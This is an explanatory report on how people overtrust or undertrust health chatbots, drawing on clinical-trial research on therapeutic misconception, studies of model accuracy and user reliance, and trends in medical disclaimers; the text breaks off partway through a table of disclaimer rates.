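# How AI Assistants Should Convey the Limits of Their Health Advice to People Who Trust Them Too Much

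## Therapeutic misconception, informed consent and health chatbots

AI assistants are conversational programs that answer questions in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Some, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose, while others, such as Woebot and Wysa, are built for health and offer exercises drawn from psychotherapy. People ask them about symptoms, lab results and worries about treatment, and within seconds get an answer from a system that has never examined them. The answer may well be good, but some people *overtrust* the system, which means they rely on it more than its reliability warrants, for example by following a wrong answer. Distrusting everything an assistant produces would mean rejecting good advice too, so the aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

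KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health policy research organization, found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, about the same share as use social media for it. Most wanted quick advice, but trouble affording or reaching care was also a reason, particularly for younger adults. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, a survey report from a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that use had jumped within a year. The biggest increases were among first-time users and adults 45 and older, and people without regular access to care had slightly higher trust. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that Americans use chatbots to make their own diagnoses and to learn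 more about lab results, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. That last finding is weak evidence of the information's quality, because someone who asks about a rash can seldom check the answer, and a confident wrong answer may feel just as helpful as a right one.

Research ethicists have dealt with a related problem for over forty years. People who join clinical trials often believe they will receive care tailored to their needs, and many still believe this after signing a form that explains otherwise.

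### Informed consent and the 1982 interviews

A clinical trial tests a treatment on a group of people to learn something that applies to future patients. To get reliable results, researchers do things that a doctor treating one patient would not. They assign treatments by chance (randomization) and may give some participants a placebo, an inactive copy of the drug. They often keep both participants and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment (double-blinding), and they fix doses and schedules in a written protocol instead of adjusting them to each person.

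For this reason researchers must first obtain informed consent, a requirement rooted in the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, list five elements. The person must be free from pressure (voluntariness) and able to decide (capacity). The researchers must give the person all the relevant information (disclosure), and the person must understand it and then make a decision. Understanding, on this account, includes both taking in the information and appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and the second part tends to fail.

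In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, with Loren Roth and Charles Lidz, published interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined trials with these features. According to Henderson, Churchill and colleagues in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (2007), many did not know what the design meant for them, and often believed that someone had chosen their medication because it was best for them personally. Appelbaum's group called this the *therapeutic misconception*.

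The standard example of therapeutic misconception is a college-educated woman of 25 in a trial that compared two medications and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, an account of a lecture that Appelbaum gave in 2021, describes her case. She knew that the trial was meant to find out which treatment worked best, and without prompting she described the three groups and said that assignment would be random and double-blind. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she had no idea, then added, "I hope it isn't by chance," and supposed that each person would probably receive the medication they needed. Asked what "random" meant, she correctly described a lottery, but after wondering aloud whether this study used one, she decided that it did not, so a clearer definition of the word would not have helped her.

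In 1987 Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues reported on 88 participants in psychiatric research. According to Psychiatric News, 60% were unaware of random assignment, 50% believed their dose would be based on their clinical needs, and 44% did not realize they might get a placebo. Some researchers replied that this was to be expected of psychiatric patients, but later work found misunderstandings among other patients too. For *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials* (2004), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 155 people from 40 trials on a range of diseases. When asked directly about risks and disadvantages, 23.9% named none, and only 13.5% named a disadvantage that came from the research design itself.

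*Why Is Therapeutic Misconception So Prevalent?* (2015) attributes the belief's persistence after a full explanation mainly to a difference in how researchers and participants frame a trial, and much less to poor disclosure or participants' incompetence. Researchers see a trial as a way to find out whether a treatment works, while most participants see it in terms of their own medical problem and interpret each new fact accordingly. More facts therefore do little until that frame changes. This is the idea behind scientific reframing, a remedy that Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) tested in a randomized trial in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*.

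### Misconception and misestimation

For its first 25 years, the term "therapeutic misconception" had no agreed definition, and studies that measured it were often measuring different things. Henderson and colleagues tried to agree on a definition at a workshop in 2005 but got stuck on a test question that asked whether the purpose of a study is to help only the patients in it, only future patients, or both. Everyone rejected the first answer, but they could not agree which of the other two was correct.

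Their definition steps around the quarrel. A person has the therapeutic misconception when he or she does not understand that the *defining* purpose of clinical research is to produce generalizable knowledge, whether or not participants may also benefit. They broke this down into five things a participant should grasp:

- The study exists to answer a scientific question for the sake of future patients.
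- Some tests and procedures may serve only that question.
- Doctors often know less about the risks and benefits than they do with standard treatment.
- A strict protocol typically governs doses, timing and other medications.
- The clinician is also an investigator.

Overestimating the benefit is missing from the list, and deliberately so. Someone can know perfectly well that a trial is research and still have inflated hopes of it. The bioethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady had already given that error its own name, *therapeutic misestimation*: getting the chance of benefit or harm wrong. A misconception is a mistake about what the activity is, and a misestimation is a mistake about the odds. Horng and Grady held that a misconception is always an ethical problem, while the seriousness of a misestimation depends on how large it is and who makes it. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023),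 in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, illustrate this with a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. For her the error could hardly matter more. (Expecting good clinical care during a trial is not in itself a misconception, according to a 2001 report by the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission that Henderson and colleagues quote.)

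Some ethicists treat misestimation as one kind of misconception, others put both on a continuum, and Heynemann and colleagues mostly use one word for both. The distinction still seems worth keeping, partly because beliefs about the odds of a response go out of date faster than beliefs about a trial's purpose. In early-phase cancer trials under one US National Cancer Institute program, the share of patients whose tumors responded on imaging rose from 4.2% in 1974–1982 to 12.2% in 2000–2019, while the purpose of such trials changed much less. A patient who expected a one-in-eight chance of a response would have been far too optimistic in the first period and about right in the second.

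### How much trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies, covering 135 groups of participants, to estimate how many people understood what they had agreed to. They estimated that 75.8% knew they could withdraw at any time, 62.4% had no therapeutic misconception, and 54.9% could name at least one risk. The fewest participants understood placebos and randomization. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) updated the analysis in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, with 117 studies and 22,118 participants.

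| Share of participants who understood | Tam and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 97.5% |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| That taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| That the study compares treatments | 62.9% | 68.1% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 39.4% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 4.8% |

The two reviews agree on which items are poorly understood, but their estimates differ widely. The 4.8% figure for placebo is unreliable because Wu and colleagues also break the same item down by countries' level of development, and those rates run from 24.9% to 64%, which cannot average to 4.8%. The older estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 38.4% to 67.6%. For both items, the evidence supports little more than "around half, perhaps fewer".

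The 62.4% figure needs care for a different reason. Tam and colleagues counted people as having a therapeutic misconception if they did not know that success was uncertain, which is closer to what Horng and Grady call a misestimation. The items nearest to the 2007 definition are the nature of the study, which 74.7% of participants understood, and its purpose, which 69.6% understood. Depending on the item, between about a quarter and two fifths of participants misunderstood something basic.

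These figures may also overstate how well participants understood. Studies that asked open questions, which people answer in their own words, found lower understanding of the trial's purpose, its voluntary nature and the right to withdraw than studies that offered a choice of answers. People with less education were less likely to understand the nature of the trial, placebo, randomization and the freedom to leave. Tam and colleagues found no improvement on any item over 30 years, even though many people worked on better consent procedures during that time. They suggest that trials have grown more complicated, that researchers have not tried hard enough, that understanding has reached its ceiling, or that their analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a gain.

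Research participants are poor judges of how well they understand a study. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 questionnaire studies, including one of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina. In that study, 83.5% of patients recalled reading the whole consent form and 51.4% rated their knowledge of the study as high. When tested, only 14.3% had a high level of knowledge, so most of those who rated their knowledge as high had overestimated it.

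### From trials to assistants

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, applied the term "therapeutic misconception" to mental health chatbots. In their invented example, a patient named Jane travels about two hours a week to see a therapist, then loses her job. The therapist offers her a chatbot for $10 a month and explains that it will track her moods, provide some cognitive behavioral therapy (structured exercises for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits) and alert the therapist if she gets worse. Jane improves, and she tells the chatbot things she never told the therapist. Months later, under stress from a new job, she tells it she is having thoughts of suicide. It responds with a severity questionnaire, exercises and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls her. The chatbot has done what the therapist said it would, but Jane is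 disappointed because she had come to expect from it what she had received from a human therapist.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon describe four ways therapeutic misconception can arise: marketing that presents a chatbot as a therapist, a user's bond with a program that cannot reciprocate it, biased design that leads to harmful advice, and a failure to support the user's autonomy. Marketing is the best documented of the four. Woebot's website stated that the app should "not replace clinical care", but also that traditional care is not always there when people need it and that providers need to eliminate waitlists. A reader could reasonably take these claims about traditional care as cancelling the disclaimer.

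Jane's case shows how the concept could apply to a chatbot, but not how often real users make her mistake. It also does not separate the two errors, since Jane both takes the chatbot for a substitute therapist (a misconception) and overestimates what it can do in a crisis (a misestimation). An assistant that tells people it is a computer program addresses at most the misconception. To address the misestimation, it would have to tell them roughly how often it is wrong, and about what, and that information goes out of date quickly as models improve.

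Much of the evidence from trials seems to carry over to health assistants. Like trial participants, users come with a personal worry about their own body or their own child, and the assistant's reply resembles a consultation, with questions about symptoms, medical vocabulary and advice addressed to "you." Attention is also persuasive. Heynemann and colleagues note that some trial participants take the extra scans and visits as a sign of closer monitoring, and an assistant offers patient, fluent attention at any hour. Wording can also lead people to expect more than they will get. In Psychiatric News, Appelbaum blames part of the confusion on researchers' habits of giving trials names such as MIRACL and BEST and avoiding the word "experiment."

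Consent forms usually come with a conversation, yet a quarter or more of research participants still misunderstand something basic about the study. A chatbot's terms of use, which nobody explains and most users presumably skip, are unlikely to inform people better.

In one respect, users of health assistants are worse protected than the trial participants whose confusion of research with treatment has worried ethicists since 1982. A trial has a protocol, an ethics committee that reviews it, and a meeting where the person can ask questions before anything happens. Someone who opens an app at midnight to ask about chest pain has none of these.

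People who use health assistants may not, however, be making the error at the center of the 2007 definition. A trial participant who thinks that random assignment will pick the right drug for her is wrong about whose needs the procedure serves. A developer may have built an assistant to help the person who is asking, and its answer does depend on what she says about herself, so she is not making the participant's mistake if she believes that the advice is meant for her. She may still not realize that usually no one has examined her, no clinician has read the exchange and no one will follow up with her. Developers also have commercial motives, and a test based on one defining purpose works less well when purposes are mixed. Purposes are increasingly mixed in trials too. Heynemann and colleagues point out that US cancer guidelines say the "best management of any patient with cancer is in a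 clinical trial."

The harm also differs. Henderson and colleagues argue that trial participants who lacked essential information may be wronged even if they benefit and suffer little or no physical harm, because they never made a meaningful choice. With an assistant, the more pressing worry is that someone follows a wrong answer and gets sicker, so understanding what the assistant is matters mostly because it affects how people use its answers. Like the woman who could define "random", a user might be able to recite an assistant's limits and still act as though they applied to somebody else.

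In an invented case, a mother who reads little speaks to an assistant by phone. She lives three hours from the nearest clinic, and her two-year-old has had a fever for two days.

A parent who asks a health chatbot about her child's fever may believe that a nurse is replying, or that someone will call back if the child gets worse. She may instead know that it is a program but think it is never wrong about fevers. Telling her that she is talking to a computer would correct only the first misunderstanding, and either one could keep her at home when she should be leaving for the clinic.

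## Finding out where people trust health chatbots too much or too little

If the mother in the fever example always does what her assistant recommends, whether she trusts it too much depends on how often it is right. Following it every time would be sensible if it gave bad advice about fevers once in ten thousand conversations, but would put her child at serious risk if it did so once in five. A survey of how much people trust chatbots therefore cannot show that they trust them too much without a separate measure of how good the advice was.

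### How reliable current assistants are

Assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent answers. These models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but exam questions are tidier than real cases. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from 100 real messages in which doctors asked specialists for advice about a patient, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then recorded which of these actions 20 language models and four specialized clinical tools recommended.

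Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Even the worst system did better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Lay readers will find these especially hard to catch, since nothing on the screen looks wrong. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

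Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose or clinical AI systems perform better. Vishwanath and colleagues reported in June 2026 that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, outperform OpenEvidence, a specialized tool for clinicians. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the heated debate that followed. In the NOHARM test, however, Wu and colleagues found that the clinical tools, which look up documents before answering, did better than the four top-scoring general models. Members of the public presumably use general-purpose assistants most of the time. For them, this ranking matters less than the wide differences in performance between models, and few will know how their own assistant compares.

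Doctors wrote the cases in that test, and patients describe their problems differently. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to an assistant that Google had built on Gemini. Some also reported a clinician's diagnosis, and for 517 of them doctors checked whether it was among the assistant's top five suggestions. It was there more often than in lists made by other doctors who had read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, who could not ask the patients anything. Using an automated grader on larger groups, the researchers estimated that the assistant's five suggestions included the reported diagnosis 77.7% of the time for Fitbit users and 72.6% for a separate panel of 1,509 Americans, so it missed the diagnosis roughly a quarter of the time.

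*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a Google system called AMIE in a primary care clinic, where it interviewed patients by text chat before urgent appointments. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had no access to medical records. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that physicians watched every chat live and never had to stop one for preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six and noted one made-up statement. These results are encouraging, but with only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Also, nobody monitors the chat when a person uses an app at home.

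### Whether people can tell good answers from bad ones

The best-known experiment on overtrust, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020. The researchers took 150 medical questions and their answers from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and used GPT-3 to generate a second set of answers. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. They then recruited 300 people, 100 for each of three experiments. Each participant read ten questions, each paired with a doctor's answer, a high-accuracy AI answer or a low-accuracy AI answer.

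In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Their confidence averaged around 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

Participants in the second experiment did not know where the answers came from. They imagined being the patient, said whether each answer was valid, and rated it on other points from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

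| Average rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The comparison between the last two columns is what matters for appropriate reliance, though much of the attention has gone to people liking the AI's answers at least as much as the doctors'. Participants rightly trusted the low-accuracy answers a little less and were a little more inclined to look further. But their willingness to follow the advice differed by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no significant difference in it among the three kinds of answer.

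One published example shows why a lay reader would struggle. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed." If the doctor is right, GPT-3's answer points the patient toward the wrong operation, but the hedge makes it sound careful.

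In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labeled all the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The labels mostly made little difference. The "doctor" label did raise trust in the high-accuracy AI answers, but not in the low-accuracy ones.

The study probably overstates how badly people judged the answers. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the four physicians said "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than wrong. The physicians also seem to have known that they were grading an AI. When six other physicians graded the same material for Shekar and colleagues without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. If some of the "low-accuracy" answers were acceptable, participants were right to trust them. The participants were also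 mostly under 50, judged single answers without being able to ask follow-up questions, and were not reading about their own illnesses. The study still supports the narrower finding that people who read a medical answer with no other context get little help from the text in judging whether it is right.

### Why people did worse than the models they used

Real users can ask follow-up questions, which should help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home must decide whether and how to get care. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache during a night out. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed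 the conditions that a person should consider.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose a disposition and named the conditions that had led them to it. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

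On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right disposition, meaning the level of care to seek, 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Participants in all four groups chose correctly about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

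Part of the loss happened before the model made any suggestion. In conversation with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when given the full scenarios. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the model toward a narrow answer. People leave things out because they do not know which symptoms matter, and a doctor deals with this by asking.

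The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In another, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line to a person in Britain. Two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

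Most of the loss came afterwards. A relevant condition appeared in about two thirds of the conversations but in only about one third of the final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Their selection was barely better than picking from the model's suggestions at random, which is about what one would expect from the ratings that Shekar and colleagues collected. Two participants explained their choices in terms better suited to a human adviser, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident." Another more cleverly held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

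This experiment contains at least as much evidence of undertrust as of overtrust, though people often cite it for the latter. When a model mentions the right condition and the user leaves it out of the final answer, the user has trusted the model too little, or at least has not recognized which part of its reply to trust. A stronger warning would not have helped these users and might have led them to drop even more correct suggestions.

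Developers often try to predict such problems without recruiting people, by having a second language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either every time or never. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people would choose a disposition, and did not predict whether people would name a relevant condition. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions were no better at predicting people's results.

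### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are far behind those of late 2026. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), published in August, still relies on that experiment for evidence about patients. It argues that medical tests of AI start from ready-made cases and so skip the stage at which patients put their problem into words. High scores on such cases therefore don't show how well a model will do when a worried person types the first message.

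Newer work bears on both halves of the problem. On missing information, Breda and colleagues randomly assigned their Fitbit users to one of five versions of the assistant. In one version, users led the conversation, as they do with most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the assistant kept asking questions before settling on a final list, and these versions were on average 27.6% more accurate. Developers seem able to fix most of this part of the gap.

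The other half, choosing among suggestions, may be harder to fix. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for the NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, improved the plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested, and they scored below the best models working alone. If the physicians had included those actions, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the model. If trained doctors discard good suggestions from a strong model, members of the public probably still do too, although a better model may give them fewer wrong suggestions to choose from.

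### What people do with the advice in their own lives

Bad choices in an experiment don't make anyone sicker, so researchers should also ask what people do at home. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Of those 63, 48.4% had followed the advice and 19.4% had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

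Following the advice less often suggests that people were cautious, but checking it less often suggests that they weren't. Perhaps many people asked a chatbot out of curiosity and had no reason to check the answer because they did nothing with it. With only 63 users, the 48.4% also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The survey is useful but weak evidence against the idea that people accept whatever a chatbot tells them.

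*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a much larger trial from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found more compliance. Its 2,302 participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice (73.0% for health topics), compared with 59.5% of the control group.

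People who mostly follow harmless everyday suggestions are not making an obvious mistake, so a rate of three in four does not by itself show overtrust. An automated filter, backed by a manual review, found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the model's messages and blocked them, though the researchers did not check whether the advice was medically accurate. The more worrying result is that people hardly adjusted to the stakes. A careful person might take a walk after dinner because a chatbot suggested it, but would want another opinion before stopping a medication. In the study, more than 60% still followed the advice when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% did so when their problem was very severe.

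The two studies are hard to compare because one asked about past use of any chatbot, while the other asked about a single long conversation with a model that the researchers had told to give advice. Both relied on people's own reports.

### Who overtrusts

In clinical trials, people with less education understood less of what they had signed, but Luettgau and colleagues found no effect of education on whether people followed a chatbot's advice. Younger people, religious people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow it. Yun and Bickmore found that younger people were also more likely to use chatbots for health. Experience does not seem to make people warier, though experienced users may follow more advice partly because they ask better questions and get better answers.

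Knowing how the technology works may matter more than schooling. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 people a short quiz on language models before asking them about health information. Among those who saw only a standard disclaimer, people with a weaker understanding of the models trusted them more. They were also, worryingly, more confident that they could decide when to rely on them. The quiz had only two questions, so it was a crude measure of understanding.

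The evidence on health literacy is limited. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients use language models over the course of an illness, found that people with lower literacy often could not judge whether a reply was credible. The paper raises the concern that they will accept harmful advice because it sounds professional and is neatly structured. This is plausible and fits what Shekar and colleagues found even in a general sample, but it does not show how large the difference between groups is.

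None of these studies counted how often each group followed wrong answers. They show who trusts chatbots more, but who overtrusts them most is still unknown. A developer who assumed that overtrust was mainly a problem among older or less educated users would miss young, confident, frequent users, who may be at just as much risk on current evidence.

### Why general distrust is the wrong aim

A warning meant to reduce overtrust can make people reject more answers without helping them tell which ones are wrong. For example, an assistant might give someone 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the person might at first follow all of them. If a warning then makes the person reject half of them at random, because they can't tell which are wrong, the person avoids 5 errors but loses 45 correct answers. Of the 50 answers the person still follows, 90% are right, the same share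 as before.

| What the person does | Right answers followed (of 90) | Wrong answers followed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90 | 10 |
| Rejects half at random | 45 | 5 |
| Rejects 9 right answers and 8 wrong ones | 81 | 2 |

The person in the last row trusts the chatbot less than the person in the first, but does better because they reject wrong answers much more often than right ones. We can measure this *discrimination* as the share of right answers a person follows minus the share of wrong answers they follow. Someone who follows every answer scores zero (100% minus 100%), and so does someone who rejects half of them at random (50% minus 50%). The person in the last row scores 70 points (90% minus 20%).

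A measure of overall accuracy can fail to show where people trust a chatbot too much or too little. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that doctors were more accurate overall with a model's help but also came to rely on it when it was wrong.

Rejecting answers at random can still be worthwhile if errors are harmful enough. In the example, it means losing nine correct answers for every error avoided, so it helps only if following a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as missing a right one. That may well be true for advice about chest pain, but surely not for advice about a cold. As assistants improve, random rejection loses more correct answers for each error avoided. If 97 answers in 100 are right, it loses about 32, so a blanket warning that made sense for GPT-3 could do more harm than good with a current model.

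How much people lose by ignoring a chatbot also depends on what they do instead. The control group in Bean's experiment did at least as well as the chatbot users, so people with a search engine and some general knowledge would have lost little by ignoring a 2024 chatbot. Someone whose only alternative is to do nothing could lose far more. In the NOHARM cases, doing nothing was more dangerous than following the advice of any system tested.

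Existing warnings seem to work mostly by lowering trust in general. Zhou and colleagues showed one group a standard disclaimer and had four other groups read a series of cards about specific risks of language models. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but did not make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who had done well on the quiz did gain confidence, while those who had done badly lost more trust and gained no confidence. No one in the study had to accept or reject an actual answer, so participants may have come to distrust good and bad advice alike.

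A line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under all 100 answers in the example, so it cannot help anyone find the 10 that are wrong. A warning can do that only if it varies from one answer to the next. For instance, it might appear when the assistant is judging a rash it has not seen, but not when it is explaining what a common drug is for.

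## Telling people at the outset what the assistant is

A fixed notice might correct false beliefs about the assistant, such as that a nurse is replying or that someone will call back, though it cannot show which answers are wrong. Developers can write the notice as a disclaimer, which states only that the assistant is an AI, not a doctor, and that its answers are not medical advice. Or they can write an explanation, which adds how the assistant works and why that limits it. For example, it has only the information people give it, so it cannot account for a symptom they leave out.

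An explanation of the assistant's limits takes longer to read than a statement that it is not a doctor, but people can act on it. The mother with the feverish two-year-old may already know that her assistant is not a doctor, and she can do little with that fact. If she learns that it has no information about her child beyond what she tells it, she might add that the child has stopped drinking. Participants in Bean's experiment often left out necessary details, so this explanation could help a good deal if people acted on it.

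### The trial of scientific reframing

The best evidence for explaining instead of disclaiming comes from research ethics. Christopher and colleagues recruited patients in Massachusetts who were under treatment for heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, and asked each to consider joining a made-up trial for their own condition. Everyone watched a narrated consent presentation on a tablet. About half, chosen at random, first watched a 12-minute slideshow on why researchers run trials the way they do. It also had narration, and animations to help people who read little or see poorly. It covered five points:

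- Researchers run a trial because they do not know whether the new treatment is better than the standard one. If they knew, they would not need the trial.
- Chance decides who gets which treatment, and the researcher cannot influence it. Otherwise the groups might differ from the start.
- The protocol limits doses and extra medications, because the comparison would not be valid without those limits.
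- Neither the patient nor the doctor knows which drug the patient is getting, so their expectations cannot distort the results.
- All of this makes the results more trustworthy. None of it improves the care of the people taking part.

An ordinary consent form usually gives the rules of a trial without the reasons. The woman in Appelbaum's example knew the rule and could define "random," but she decided that it did not apply to her. She might have found the rule harder to dismiss if she had also known why the researchers needed it.

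The 154 people who finished then completed a ten-item questionnaire, scored from 10 to 50, on which higher scores mean more misconception. Those who had seen the slideshow averaged 24.9 and the others 30.9, a difference of 6 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.0). Christopher and colleagues equate this with getting two or three more items right.

Researchers had worried that people who understood trials better would refuse to join them. In this study, 52.4% of the slideshow group and 56.3% of the control group said they would take part, which is not a significant difference. But the study was too small to rule out a drop in willingness of about 20 percentage points or a rise of about 10.

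The abstract gives the slideshow group's score as 26.4 instead of 24.9. This matters because the researchers had set 5 points as the smallest meaningful difference, and 26.4 is only 4.5 points below the control group's score. The lower figure fits the reported difference of 6 points. The higher one may be an average adjusted for education, since a gap of 4.5 points would give a p-value close to the one the abstract reports after that adjustment. If so, the higher figure is arguably fairer, because 43% of the slideshow group had a college degree, compared with 31% of the control group, and people with more education had fewer misconceptions.

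Less educated people scored worse in both groups. The slideshow seemed to help at every level of education, but the study could not show whether it helped everyone equally. The participants were mostly white and well educated, and they had nothing at stake because the trials were hypothetical. They answered the questionnaire right after watching. The control group watched nothing in place of the slideshow, so some of the effect may come from spending 12 more minutes on the subject. Still, in this randomized trial, an explanation corrected a belief that ordinary disclosure had left in place.

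### How often assistants state their limits now

Disclaimers have become rare in the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common health questions. It counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if the answer said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. By this measure, disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

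The downward trend is clear, even though it starts from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and models from the same year could differ greatly. Among those released in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. Disclaimers were also less common where a mistake can do the most harm. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions.

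Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images to AI models, and report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure cannot be a plain average across models. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images depending on the type, so the average would be about 10% even if the other three gave none.

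For newer models, the best evidence covers only mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 cases, each as a clinician, a relative and the patient might describe it, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Of all the answers, 11% included a disclaimer and 85% advised seeing a professional. When the question came from a patient or relative, the figures were 14% and 95%. The table gives the rates for some of these models on the patients' versions.

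| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Gave a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

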